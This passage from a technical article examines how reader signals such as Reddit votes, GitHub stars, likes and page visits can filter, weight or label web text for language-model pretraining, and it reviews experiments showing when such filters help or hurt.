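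If a pipeline removes duplicates before it attaches votes, it may keep a copy that nobody voted on and delete the original, losing the original's votes. Adding up the signals from all copies before removing any of them avoids this.

Pages also change. A link that Reddit users approved in 2012 may now lead to an advertisement because somebody else bought the domain. Common Crawl keeps its old crawls, so a builder can often look for the version captured closest to the date of the votes.

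### Page scores and host scores

A page-level score uses evidence about the page itself, while a host-level score gives every page on a host the same value. Host-level scores cover far more of the web, because a page with no recorded readers usually sits on a host that has some data. When Badoni and colleagues gave each document the centrality of its host, only about 5 percent of documents had hosts missing from the graph and had to be discarded.

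How much this costs depends on how similar the pages of a host are. Ostendorff applied ten content classifiers to 3.01 million pages on 532,628 hosts and calculated what share of the variation in scores lay between hosts:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

A value of 1 would mean that all pages on a host get the same score, and a value of 0 would mean that knowing the host doesn't help predict a page's score. The values for the ten classifiers were between 0.43 and 0.62.

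A few pages are enough for a rough estimate of a host's quality. The proportion of good pages in a sample of three had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the proportion among the host's remaining pages. Sampling five pages raised this to 0.57, and the gains levelled off at around 15 to 20 pages. The estimate may be worse for pages outside the crawl, since Ostendorff could only sample pages that Common Crawl had selected.

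The remaining 38 to 57 percent of the variation is lost when pages inherit their host's score. Even a perfectly measured host average would correlate with individual page scores at only about 0.66 to 0.79 (the square root of the ICC).

These figures describe classifier scores, and readership probably varies more within a host than they do. On the news sites that Gabielkov and colleagues followed, a small minority of links received most of the clicks, and a host average would hide nearly all of the difference between links.

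Host scores can also rank pages badly, because every page gets the score of its host. In Badoni and colleagues' data, facebook.com has a betweenness score of 0.198 and en.wikipedia.org has 0.025, so any public Facebook post counts as about eight times as central as any Wikipedia article. A site of personal essays and creative prose scores around 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup>. The same essays would get a much higher score on a large blogging platform that keeps all its writers on one host.

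### Missing values, age and exposure

A page may have no votes because nobody posted it on the site that supplied the data, its address failed to match the one in the data, or a privacy rule removed the record. It may also have none because thousands of people saw it and none of them liked it. Only this last case is evidence against the page, and builders can't identify it from votes alone. They therefore need to store "unknown" separately from zero and, where possible, record how many people had the chance to react.

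Older pages have had longer to collect links and visits. One remedy is to count only reactions from a fixed period, such as the first 90 days after publication. Another is to compare each page with others from the same year. This also adjusts for changes in the size of a platform's audience, because 50 votes meant more on Reddit in 2008, when the site was small, than they do now. Both methods need a publication date, which many pages lack or state wrongly. The date a crawler first fetched the page is a usable substitute, because the page can't be newer than that.

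A page's exposure matters as much as its age. For search results, a builder can divide the clicks a page received by the number expected for its position. Suppose users click on 25 percent of results in first place and 2 percent of those in eighth. A page shown 1,000 times in first place should get 250 clicks. If it gets 200, its ratio is 0.8. A page shown 1,000 times in eighth place should get 20 clicks, and if it gets 40, its ratio is 2. The second page did better for its position, although it had only a fifth as many clicks.

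Google's existing European dataset contains the average position, impressions and clicks needed to correct clicks for search position. This correction can go too far, since a page may rank first partly because earlier users found it useful. Randomly swapping neighbouring results would separate the effect of position from the effect of the page itself, but only the search engine can run that experiment. Reddit's public archives include scores but not view counts, so the best available substitute is to compare posts from the same forum and month.

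### Correcting small counts

Dividing votes by views creates a new problem, because a page with few views can get an extreme rate by luck. The usual solution is shrinkage, which pulls each page's rate towards an average and pulls harder when there is less evidence:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{votes} + m \cdot p}{\text{views} + m}$$

Here *p* is the average rate for comparable pages, which serves as the prior, and *m* is the prior's weight, measured in views. If *p* is 0.5 percent and *m* is 1,000, every page starts with 5 imaginary votes from 1,000 imaginary views.

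| Page | Votes | Views | Raw rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely seen | 30 | 10,000 | 0.30% | 0.32% |
| Little seen, well liked | 6 | 300 | 2.00% | 0.85% |
| Widely seen, no votes | 0 | 10,000 | 0% | 0.05% |
| Barely seen, no votes | 0 | 20 | 0% | 0.49% |
| No record | unknown | unknown | none | 0.50% |

The raw rate for the page with 6 votes is almost seven times the rate for the page with 30. After shrinkage it is still higher, but by a factor of less than three. The two pages with zero votes get very different estimates, although a simple count would treat them alike. A page with no record gets the average, which is the sensible guess when nothing else is known.

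The value of *m* should reflect how much pages really differ. If their true rates have a standard deviation of σ around the average, the matching value is

$$m = \frac{p(1-p)}{\sigma^2} - 1$$

so a prior worth 1,000 views fits a group of pages whose true rates typically lie within about 0.22 percentage points of 0.5 percent. This assumes that people vote independently. Early votes attract later ones on some sites, so 30 votes may represent fewer than 30 separate judgments, and a larger *m* is then safer.

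Shrinkage can also combine host and page scores if the builder sets *p* to the host's average instead of the web's. On a host that averages 0.8 percent, a page with no record would start at 0.8 percent, and the page with 6 votes from 300 views would get 1.08 percent. As a page gathers views, its own record gradually outweighs its host's.

### Bots and AI answers

These corrections assume that a view is a person looking at a page, which is less and less true. In a presentation on its traffic, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that bots produce 35 percent of its page views and 65 percent of its most expensive traffic. Bot traffic is expensive to serve because bots visit every page, including obscure ones, while people mostly read popular pages that nearby servers have already stored.

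Bot visits therefore distort the counts most for pages with few human readers. If 200 of the 300 views in the example above came from bots, the page's adjusted rate should be 1.0 percent instead of 0.85, so the bots make the page look worse than it is. A filter based on visits alone would instead overestimate the page's audience by a factor of three.

In 2025, Gizmodo reported that the Wikimedia Foundation had found that most of an apparent surge in human readers from Brazil were bots, and had revised its method for telling the two apart. The new figures showed human visits down by about 8 percent over several months compared with the same period in 2024. View counts from other sites may be less reliable, because few sites have as much reason or expertise to check them. Even Wikimedia's revised figures are probably too high. Bot detection always misses a significant share of bots, according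 to an article in The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors.

AI agents that browse on someone's behalf make visit counts harder to interpret. An agent may use an ordinary browser, so its visit can look human. The visit is some evidence that the page is useful, because the user wanted something from it, but the user may never have seen the page. A builder looking for a human audience should exclude the agent visits it can identify, while one looking for useful text might count them separately.

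Meanwhile, people are visiting some sources less. The Wikimedia Foundation attributes Wikipedia's decline in visits to social media and generative AI, especially search engines that answer questions directly, often with Wikipedia's own content. The Signpost cites figures from the analytics company Similarweb showing that monthly visits fell by over 1.1 billion, or 23 percent, between 2022 and 2025. The article's author doubts that AI summaries are the main cause and suspects that younger people have turned from reading articles to scrolling through short fragments.

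The cause of a drop in visits affects which pages a visit-based filter would undervalue. AI answers probably take the most visits from pages that settle a short factual question, since the reader no longer needs to click. A shift in habits would reduce visits to long articles more. In both cases a page can lose half its visitors without getting worse, and people who never open it may still get its contents from a model trained on it.

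Comparing a page only with others on the same subject in the same month removes part of this distortion. Builders can also use counts from before 2022, when AI answers and AI agents were rare, but only for pages that had been published by then.

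## Turning a signal into a filter or a sampling weight

After matching a signal to pages and correcting it for age and exposure, a builder has a score for some documents and nothing for most of them. The builder can use the score as a cut-off, to train a content classifier, as a sampling weight, to rank similar documents, or as a label included with the text during the model's training. These designs require different things of the signal and differ greatly in how they treat documents without a score.

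### Hard thresholds

A hard threshold keeps every document that scores at or above a fixed value and drops the rest, as WebText did with its minimum of 3 karma. This rule is easy to explain and reproduce. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model whose whole training run outsiders can audit. Its team kept only the FineWeb-Edu documents with an educational score of at least 3, roughly a quarter of the total.

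A filter can also set a threshold on how many people took part. *StarCoder* (2023), which describes an open model for writing code, kept GitHub discussions with at least two users. It also kept single-user discussions whose comments totaled fewer than 7,000 characters, which saved useful bug reports that nobody had replied to. Single-user discussions with more than ten events were removed regardless of length, because they often came from bots that earlier filters had missed. These rules removed 14 percent of the remaining discussions.

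The right cut-off depends on the signal and on how much text the builder needs. Li, Fang and colleagues got a score of 41.0 when they used their best classifier to keep the top 10 percent of documents, 39.8 with the top 15 percent and 38.7 with the top 20 percent. A builder can't keep the top 10 percent by raw votes, because far fewer than 10 percent of web pages have any.

### How much a threshold can gain

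A simple model shows how far a weak signal can go. Let *S* be the signal and *Q* the quality of a document, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose they are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and average quality rises in a straight line with the signal, and let *r* be their correlation. A document with signal *s* then has an expected quality of *r* × *s*. If the builder keeps the top fraction *p* of documents, those above a cut-off *t*, their average quality is

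$$E[Q \mid S > t] = r \cdot \frac{\varphi(t)}{p}$$

where φ(*t*) is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off. For the top 10 percent, *t* is 1.28 and φ(*t*) is 0.1755, so mean quality rises by 1.755*r* standard deviations. A signal with a correlation of 0.1 gains 0.18, and one with a correlation of 0.5 gains 0.88.

A builder who already has a good classifier cares about what the signal adds to it. If the two are uncorrelated with each other, the best weighted sum of them has a correlation with quality of

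$$R = \sqrt{r_1^2 + r_2^2}$$

Adding a signal with a correlation of 0.1 to a classifier with a correlation of 0.5 raises the combined correlation only to 0.51, so the gain from keeping the top tenth grows by about 0.02 standard deviations. A signal with a correlation of 0.3 would increase the gain by about 0.15. A signal's contribution grows roughly with the square of its correlation, so improving a weak signal before adding it to the filter can help far more than adding it right away.

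Even the gain of 0.02 requires a mix of five parts classifier to one part signal. If the builder standardises the two scores and averages them equally, the correlation falls to 0.42 and the filter becomes worse than the classifier alone.

The signal's overlap with the classifier matters just as much. If the two have a correlation of 0.2, the same signal adds nothing, because the classifier already accounts for everything the signal reveals about quality. Zhang and colleagues found hardly any overlap between votes and language-model judges on question-and-answer sites, which is some reason to expect little elsewhere. But little overlap doesn't make votes useful, since random numbers don't overlap with the classifier either.

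Real signals depart from this model in several ways:

- Most pages have no votes and therefore share the same value. No formula can pick the top tenth of pages by a signal that fails to distinguish most of them.
- The relation between signal and quality may bend. A signal can identify very bad pages but say little about the rest, or it can rise with quality up to a point and then fall.
- A correlation measured on the raw web usually shrinks after other filters have removed the worst pages, because the remaining ones differ less.
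- The formula averages over documents one at a time. Ten thousand excellent explanations of the same subject would score very well and make a poor corpus.

The correlation *r* must also be with usefulness for training, which is harder to measure than a reader's opinion. Li, Fang and colleagues asked 16 AI researchers and students to mark about 500 documents as good or bad training text. One filter, which asked a language model whether a document was suitable, agreed with them much more than the other filters did. It would rank a good document above a bad one about 82 percent of the time, compared with about 73 percent for both the best and the worst of the simple word-based classifiers. Yet models trained on the documents it selected scored about 28.5, while models trained on the selections of several of those classifiers scored above 31. The same team also tried filtering by PageRank, which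 did no better than random selection, so a plausible signal can have a correlation close to zero.

### Classifiers trained on well-received pages

A content classifier can carry a signal over to pages that nobody voted on, as GPT-3's filter did with Reddit karma. The classifier from *DataComp-LM* is the best-documented case. Li, Fang and colleagues built it as follows:

1. They took 100,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers.
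2. They added questions from r/ExplainLikeImFive, each joined to its highest-scoring answer, or to the longest of these in a tie. A question needed a score of at least 0 and at least 3 comments, and its best answer needed a score of at least 5. Together with the OpenHermes examples, these made up 200,000 positive examples.
3. For negative examples, they drew 200,000 random pages from a crawl that had already passed rule-based filters.
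4. They trained fastText, a small and fast classifier, on the single words and pairs of neighbouring words in each example.
5. They scored every document in the pool and kept the top 10 percent.

Reddit votes affected only the choice of answers in the second step. The threshold score of 5 is low and probably mainly excludes threads that hardly anyone saw.

The resulting model also beat the one with a GPT-3-style reference set on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, answering 29.2 percent of questions correctly. The GPT-3-style version got 24.4 percent, about what guessing would produce. A model trained with the same settings but no classifier scored 38.3 on the main scale, compared with 37.5 for the GPT-3-style version and 34.7 for the version that used OpenWebText2 alone. Selecting pages that resemble those Reddit users had linked to was therefore worse than using no classifier,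 at least in this test. The team did not explore the variation between runs in depth, so the smaller of these gaps may be noise.

The strongest argument for the design is that a classifier trained on a few hundred thousand examples can score billions of pages with little compute. *MiniCPM4* (2025), whose classifier also had r/ExplainLikeImFive answers among its positive examples, estimates that fastText can process 15 trillion tokens in under 1,000 hours on a server with 80 CPUs. A classifier based on a language model would need about 6,000 hours on GPUs.

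A quality filter trained on English text can also work in other languages. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), researchers rebuilt the FineWeb-Edu and *DataComp-LM* classifiers on multilingual text models and trained language models on English and 20 other languages. Filtering with a FineWeb-Edu classifier trained only on English examples still produced clearly better models than using the same corpora without such a filter. A signal from a mostly English site might therefore help select text in languages that its users rarely write, although that classifier learned from a language model's ratings and not from votes.

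The weakness is that the classifier learns what popular pages look like and has no way to learn whether anyone read a given page. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, an ideal classifier gives a text *x* the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{+}(x)}{p_{+}(x) + p_{-}(x)}$$

where *p*<sub>+</sub>(*x*) is how common such text is among the positive examples and *p*<sub>−</sub>(*x*) how common it is among the negative ones. The score depends only on the text, so two identical articles get the same score even if one has a million readers and the other has none.

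The formula also shows why the negative examples matter. The *DataComp-LM* classifier was trained to distinguish popular answers from random web pages, so it could succeed by recognising the tone and layout of an explanation. Its negative examples included no unpopular answers from the same forum. To learn what readers reward, a classifier would need negative examples that are low-scoring answers to the same questions. Subject and format would then be nearly constant across the training set, though the classifier might learn to give jokes high scores.

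According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a classifier favours the positive examples that differ most from the negative ones, so it doesn't reproduce even its own positive set. As the researchers made the filter stricter, their models became much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring part of the positive set. They argue that this helps, because the positive examples that resemble noisy web text are probably the poorer ones. For a builder who wants to represent what people read, this means a popular page written in an ordinary style can fail a filter that was trained on it.

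The Wikipedia-style rewrites by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz show that style alone can raise a document's score. Across 100,000 documents, the average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale from 0 to 5, and scores from two other classifiers moved even more. The scores rose in all 26 subject areas. Students who rated 100 of the documents by the same criteria scored them 0.77 points lower on average than the language model whose ratings such classifiers learn from. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

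### Sampling weights

Sampling weights keep pages in the corpus even when they have no recorded readers, and a mistaken score changes how often a document appears instead of deleting it. Weights can be fractional, with 2.5 meaning two copies and an even chance of a third.

Weighting requires a more informative signal than thresholding does. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that a classifier used for weighting must rank documents reliably over its full range, not just separate good from bad. Votes rank mid-range documents poorly, which is another reason to use a few broad tiers.

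Weighting documents by how many copies they have on the web shows the risk of choosing weights by intuition. *K2-V2* (2025) gave documents with 2 to 5 copies a weight of 3 and raised the weight in steps to 10 for those with over 1,000 copies, on the assumption that people copy good pages more often. *FineWeb2* (2025) had already criticised the same weights after finding that the most-copied documents were generally of lower quality. It instead grouped documents by number of copies and measured what share of each group its quality filters would remove. The group with the lowest share got a weight of 10, and every group with a higher share than the corpus as a whole got a weight of 1.

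The disputed weight probably did little harm in K2-V2, since documents with over 1,000 copies made up less than 0.01 percent of its training text. But quality could also drop among the posts with the most votes, which may include viral jokes. A builder can check for this by testing each tier of vote counts before setting its weight.

Some pipelines combine a threshold with weights. Li, Zhou and colleagues did this for CuraWeb. They first dropped documents below a minimum content value, then combined each remaining document's quality score with a diversity score, which is lower for documents from crowded clusters of similar text. They raised the combined score to a power, which widened the gap between good and mediocre documents. A readership signal could be added to such a formula as another term.

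Heavy weights reduce the variety of the training text. A standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted documents that would give an average as precise as the weighted one. Suppose a tenth of the documents have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 1. The weights average 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and their squares average 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9. The effective sample size is therefore 1.9² / 10.9, or 33 percent of the pool.

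Under the normal model from above, the same weights also determine the gain in average quality:

| Weight of the top tenth (others at 1) | Its share of the training text | Effective sample | Gain if *r* = 0.1 | Gain if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 36% | 58% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 53% | 33% | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Others dropped | 100% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.88 |

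A weight of 10 on a signal with a correlation of 0.1 yields a gain of less than a tenth of a standard deviation and reduces the effective sample by two thirds. A weight of 2 or 3 is easier to defend for a signal this weak. Effective sample size is only a rough guide, because it assumes that documents are independent and treats training as averaging. Losing part of the effective sample also matters less for a corpus with billions of documents than for a small one.

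### The cost of repeating documents

How often a document appears in training depends on the length of the run as well as on the document's weight. Suppose a pool of one trillion tokens gives the top tenth a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of 1. In a training run of 400 billion tokens, each top document appears about twice on average, and about a fifth of the others appear once. A hard filter that keeps only the top tenth leaves 100 billion tokens, so the same run goes through them four times. Weighting therefore involves less repetition than a strict filter, but the average quality of the training data is lower.

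Muennighoff and colleagues, cited in *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), found that up to about four passes over a dataset are as effective as new data, with diminishing returns after that. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports that, for runs that balance model size and data efficiently, the value of a further repeat falls to half that of a fresh token at around 5.3 passes.

The simplest formula for this decline multiplies the value of each new pass by a factor δ below 1. After *K* passes over *n* tokens, the data are worth

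$$n\left(1 + \delta + \dots + \delta^{K-1}\right) = n \cdot \frac{1 - \delta^{K}}{1 - \delta}$$

fresh tokens. If δ were 0.9, ten passes would count as 6.5, and no number of passes could count as more than 10. The formula is too optimistic at the far end. It predicts that extra passes eventually become useless, but in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) the model's errors began to increase again after too many repeats.

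Small sets of highly valued documents are the most exposed to this problem. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), a theoretical analysis of a much simpler kind of model, concludes that the number of useful passes grows with dataset size. Larger language models also overfit repeated data more readily. A few million top-voted pages may therefore tolerate fewer repeats than a top tier of billions of pages, even though the smaller set would need more repeats to influence a large model.

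Small trial runs can hide the harm from repetition. With the weights from the example, a trial on 19 billion tokens would include only about one in ten of the top documents and almost no repeats, while a run on 1.9 trillion tokens would go through all of them ten times. A weight of 10 could therefore look excellent in the trial and still harm the full run. *Repetition Mismatch* warns about experiments of this kind. One remedy is to shrink the pool in proportion to the training run, so that each document appears as often in the trial as it will in the full run.

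### Ranking within groups

Comparing a page only with others from the same year corrects for its age. Ranking pages within groups can also correct for language, topic or forum, since fifty votes mean much more in a forum with 2,000 members than in one with 20 million. The builder converts each score into a percentile within its group, then applies a threshold or weight to the percentile.

The selection formula shows why ranking within groups can help. Suppose half of the variation in vote counts comes from audience size and has nothing to do with quality. Removing that half reduces the noise without losing any useful signal, so the correlation with quality rises by a factor of √2, for example from 0.20 to 0.28. But if the differences between groups do reflect quality, ranking within groups discards that information, and the best page on a spam topic ranks as high as the best page on chemistry.

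*Olmo 3* avoids this problem by using mixing experiments to set how much text each of the 24 topics should supply. For each topic, the team then draws a curve that gives the number of copies for each quality percentile. The area under the curve fixes the total amount of text from the topic. In one example, the bottom 40 percent of a topic gets no copies and the top 5 percent gets the maximum of seven. The quality score therefore affects which pages represent a topic, but not how much of the corpus the topic fills.

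A single cut-off for the whole web also changes the balance of subjects. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that the usual FineWeb-Edu thresholds strongly over-represent some subject areas. Filtering by votes would probably shift the balance differently, towards whatever a platform's users enjoy discussing.

Languages need separate ranks for a similar reason. FineWeb2 argues against fixed copy counts partly because documents in smaller collections have fewer copies, so a cut-off that suits English would miss most good pages in a smaller language. The same applies to votes and links. But percentiles are unreliable in very small groups, where a few votes can decide the order. The builder may have to merge these groups or shrink their scores towards a wider average. A builder can also use groups to set quotas that protect small communities.

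### Labelling documents instead of removing them

The last design keeps every document and adds information about it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) put the host name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. The model received this label as input but was not trained to predict it. The last 10 percent of training used no labels, so that the model would also work without them. This step is necessary because a model trained only on labelled text scored 50.3 on tests without labels, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training.

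With the full method, a 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 56.7 after 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. A model trained on the 70 percent of documents that a classifier ranked best scored only 56.0, but this was a hard test for filtering because the same classifier had already been used to filter the corpus. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once.

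The labels don't have to be meaningful. When the team replaced each host name with a random string, the score was still 56.7. The labels seem to help by showing which documents belong together, and the model learns what each group is like. This helps with a readership signal, because the builder wouldn't have to decide in advance whether popular pages are better. However, an improvement from vote labels would not prove that votes track quality.

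Labeling documents with quality scores has had mixed results. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training, while quality scores and topics did not. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) then tried finer scores. A label with three quality levels had no effect, but with the same classifier's score to one decimal place, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched one trained ordinarily on 100 billion. Giving the model both the address and the fine score brought no lasting improvement over ordinary training.

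Fan and colleagues conclude that labels must be fine-grained, but granularity can't fully explain their results. Their coarse topic-and-format label had 576 possible values and had no effect, while the successful quality score had a few dozen at most. The differences are also small, with 47.3 for the fine-grained quality score and 46.7 for ordinary training.

These scores came from a classifier, but StarCoder used actual reception data. It put a project's GitHub star count in front of the project's code, grouped into five ranges so that the model wouldn't memorise exact numbers. It included this label only a fifth of the time, so the model learned to work without it. Five ranges may be too few to speed up training, if the result for three quality levels carries over, but they let a user ask for code like that in popular projects.

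Asking for a type of text in this way can have large effects. Gao and colleagues put different web addresses in front of test questions, and their model's accuracy on common-sense questions was 7.3 percentage points higher with the address of a trivia site than with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Similarly, a label for high votes might lead a model to write in whatever style voters reward, including that style's faults.

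Large models already train with some of these labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) labelled each document with its type, language, subject and source. The model had to predict the labels too for about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, and after that it only read them. *MAPLE* (2026) reports that keeping the URLs of news articles gives a modest but consistent benefit on questions whose right answer depends on the country. In experiments with artificial languages, however, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels improved results for long prompts but not for short ones, because the model became worse at guessing the type of text from a few words.

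Labelling is the least destructive way to use an uncertain signal, since a wrong label doesn't remove a document from the training data. But it saves no computation on bad pages, and it works less well when most labels are missing. When Gao and colleagues named only the most common hosts, which supplied 42 percent of the documents, and marked the others as unknown, part of the improvement disappeared. Votes would cover a far smaller share of the web, so a builder would probably have to combine them with host names or other labels that nearly every page has.

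## Testing filters built on votes, stars and likes

Researchers have run few direct tests of filters built on votes, stars or likes. Two teams trained code models with and without a filter requiring a minimum number of GitHub stars, and the filter made the models worse both times. A third team further trained finished chat models on very popular tweets, which damaged their reasoning. The vote thresholds that corpus builders apply to Reddit have a better reputation, but much less evidence supports them.

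### What a fair test needs

Even an ablation with equal model sizes, tokens and compute is not enough to judge a strict filter, because the filtered pool is smaller and the model has to read it more often. The remedy is a third model, trained on a random subset as small as the filtered one. If *F*, *R* and *U* are the scores of the models trained on the filtered, random and unfiltered text, the total effect splits into two parts:

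$$F - U = \underbrace{(F - R)}_{\text{choice of documents}} + \underbrace{(R - U)}_{\text{smaller pool}}$$

Suppose the model trained on unfiltered data scores 50, the one trained on a random subset scores 46, and the one trained on filtered data scores 48. Filtering lowers the score by 2 points, but the filtered documents are still better than a random selection. A builder with a much larger crawl could therefore benefit from the filter. Without the random subset for comparison, the builder would conclude that the signal is worthless.

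Researchers also need to separate popularity from length and topic. If popular posts are mostly short jokes, comparing popular with unpopular posts partly compares short jokes with everything else. Researchers can compare posts of similar length on similar subjects, or train on each of four groups: short popular posts, short unpopular posts, long popular posts and long unpopular posts.

Small benchmarks add noise. The original HumanEval, a common coding test, has 164 problems, so one more solved problem moves the score by 0.6 percentage points. Repeating each run with a different random seed would show how much of a score gap is due to chance, but few teams pay for the extra runs. None of the tests below meets all these conditions.

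### GitHub stars

GitHub stars were already in use as a quality filter, for example in The Pile, when the open collaboration BigCode tested them. In *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023), BigCode trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on Python, Java and JavaScript files from GitHub. It trained the baseline model on 268 gigabytes of code that had passed deduplication and basic rules, and another model only on files from projects with at least 5 stars. Each model was trained on 118 billion tokens.

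The star filter removed 69 percent of the data. More than 40 percent of the files came from projects with no stars, and a threshold of 10 would have removed only another 5 percent.

The filtered model did worse on every coding test. In HumanEval and MBPP, the model writes short functions, and the scores below are the percentage of problems for which at least one of 100 attempts would pass hidden checks (pass@100). The last row shows how often the model exactly restored a missing line of code.

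| Test | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, baseline → 5+ stars | 36 → 31 | 35 → 30 | 33 → 30 |
| MBPP, baseline → 5+ stars | 67 → 63 | 54 → 49 | 64 → 59 |
| Missing line, baseline → 5+ stars | 42 → 37 | 64 → 54 | 61 → 57 |

Ben Allal and colleagues measured a drop of 3 to 6 points in pass@100. Scores for a single attempt also fell, from 12 to 8 percent on the JavaScript version of HumanEval. The results agree across languages and tests, but they all come from the same two models, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent results would be. Three other filters in the same experiment either raised pass@100 on HumanEval by up to 4 points or left it unchanged.

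The star filter's result may simply reflect how little code it left, and the experiment had no random subset of equal size to rule this out. If a token covers three or four characters, the filtered model trained on each file about four to six times, and the baseline once or twice. Earlier work found that about four passes over the same data are nearly as good as new data, so the repetition probably hurt the filtered model, but not much.

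Ben Allal and colleagues argue that size is not the whole explanation, because the gap on HumanEval opened early in training. An early gap is useful evidence because, by the same estimate, the filtered model did not start repeating files until about a fifth of the way through. Up to that point, both models had trained only on new code, and the baseline had seen what amounts to a random sample of the full pool, so it could stand in for the missing random subset. A gap that opened during that stretch must come from which files the filter chose, although scores so early in training are noisy.

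The star-filtered model did beat the baseline on one task, describing Python functions in words. It scored 18.04 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, against 17.67 for the baseline. Ben Allal and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of Python in its training data, 32 percent against the baseline's 28 percent. Results from the other filters support their explanation. The model with the next-largest share of Python (30 percent) had the next-best score (17.81), and the two with about the baseline's share scored about the same as the baseline. The extra Python also makes the coding results look worse for stars, because the star-filtered model did worse than the baseline on Python problems despite training on more Python.

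*OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with two 1.5-billion-parameter models and the same 5-star threshold. The model trained on unfiltered code again did better on benchmarks. The paper reports the results as curves, without final scores, and the test also had no random subset.

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the star-filtered model wrote worse code even though it had the lower training loss, meaning that it predicted its own training text more accurately. A builder who chose between the corpora by training loss would therefore have picked the worse one. They suggest that the starred code was of higher quality but less varied, and a map of the files by content showed that the filter had shifted the overall distribution and reduced its diversity. Repetition could also have lowered the loss, because a model predicts a file better after training on it.

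Stars may fail partly because they belong to whole projects. Every file in a popular project gets the project's star count, including configuration and machine-generated code, while a student's folder of solved exercises usually has no stars. Such exercises look much more like HumanEval problems. Huang and colleagues found plenty of well-structured code rich in algorithms in what seem to be the discarded files. Their own model's scores also fell considerably when they left both exercise-style code and synthetic examples out of the last stage of training.

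This explanation also limits how widely the result applies. Tests of writing short functions can't show whether training on starred projects teaches a model to work on large programs, which is much of what people now use coding models for. There is good evidence against a star threshold for small models and short problems, but little for larger models or longer programs.

Some builders still filter by stars. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a corpus whose own GitHub crawl kept only projects with at least 10 stars before applying any other check. By BigCode's figures, that is only slightly stricter than the threshold that failed. The corpus also includes about 220 billion tokens of real code from an existing GitHub collection, so code with few stars may still get in.

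The main alternative is a milder filter based on content. *Seed-Coder* (2025) used a language model to rate code files from 0 to 10, trained a smaller model to reproduce the ratings, and dropped only about the lowest-scoring tenth of GitHub files. That left about a trillion tokens of unique code in 89 programming languages. The paper offers benchmark scores from the training run as evidence that the scorer works better than minimal rules, but it does not compare the scorer with filtering by stars.

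In the simple normal model from the previous section, a mild cut using a stronger signal can work better than a harsh cut using a weaker one. Keeping the top 31 percent of files by a signal that has a correlation of 0.1 with quality raises average quality by 0.11 standard deviations. Dropping the bottom tenth by a signal with a correlation of 0.5 raises it by 0.10 and keeps almost three times as much code. These correlations are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones for stars.

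Stars are safer for choosing which copy of identical files to keep, since even bought stars do no harm there. Huang and colleagues used them this way, as did Reflection AI. Nearly three quarters of the files Huang and colleagues collected were exact copies of others.

### Very popular tweets

The clearest attempt to separate popularity from length uses Twitter posts. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tests whether the kind of text that holds people's attention online makes models worse. The study starts with a million public posts and defines popularity as the sum of likes, retweets, replies and quotes. Its "junk" set contains tweets with more than 500 of these reactions and fewer than 30 tokens, while its control set contains tweets with no reactions and more than 100 tokens.

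Only 1.22 million tokens met the control criteria, so the researchers cut the junk set to the same size. They then trained four finished chat models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, each on one set or the other for three passes. Afterward, they used a short round of instruction tuning to restore the models' ability to answer questions.

For one of the models, Llama 3 8B, they also varied popularity and length separately and trained on two neutral sets of text. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, for which they told the model to think step by step. RULER tests whether a model can find information in long texts. AdvBench contains harmful requests, and a higher score means more dangerous answers.

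| Text used for further training | ARC-Challenge | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long tweets with no reactions | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| Tweets with no reactions, any length | 70.7 | 83.9 | 64.8 |
| Popular tweets, any length | 54.1 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Long tweets, any popularity | 75.2 | 90.1 | 61.2 |
| Short tweets, any popularity | 65.2 | 73.2 | 89.8 |
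| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Ordinary web text (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |

Selecting tweets for popularity alone lowered the ARC-Challenge score by 16.6 points, while selecting for short length lowered it by 10. Length had a larger effect than popularity on RULER and a much larger one on safety, where short tweets raised the risk score by 28.6 points and popular tweets raised it by 6.4.

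Tweet length can't easily explain the popularity result. In the full collection, tweets with over 500 reactions made up 2.84 percent of posts and 2.86 percent of tokens, so they were about as long as the average tweet. Tweets with no reactions were slightly shorter than average.

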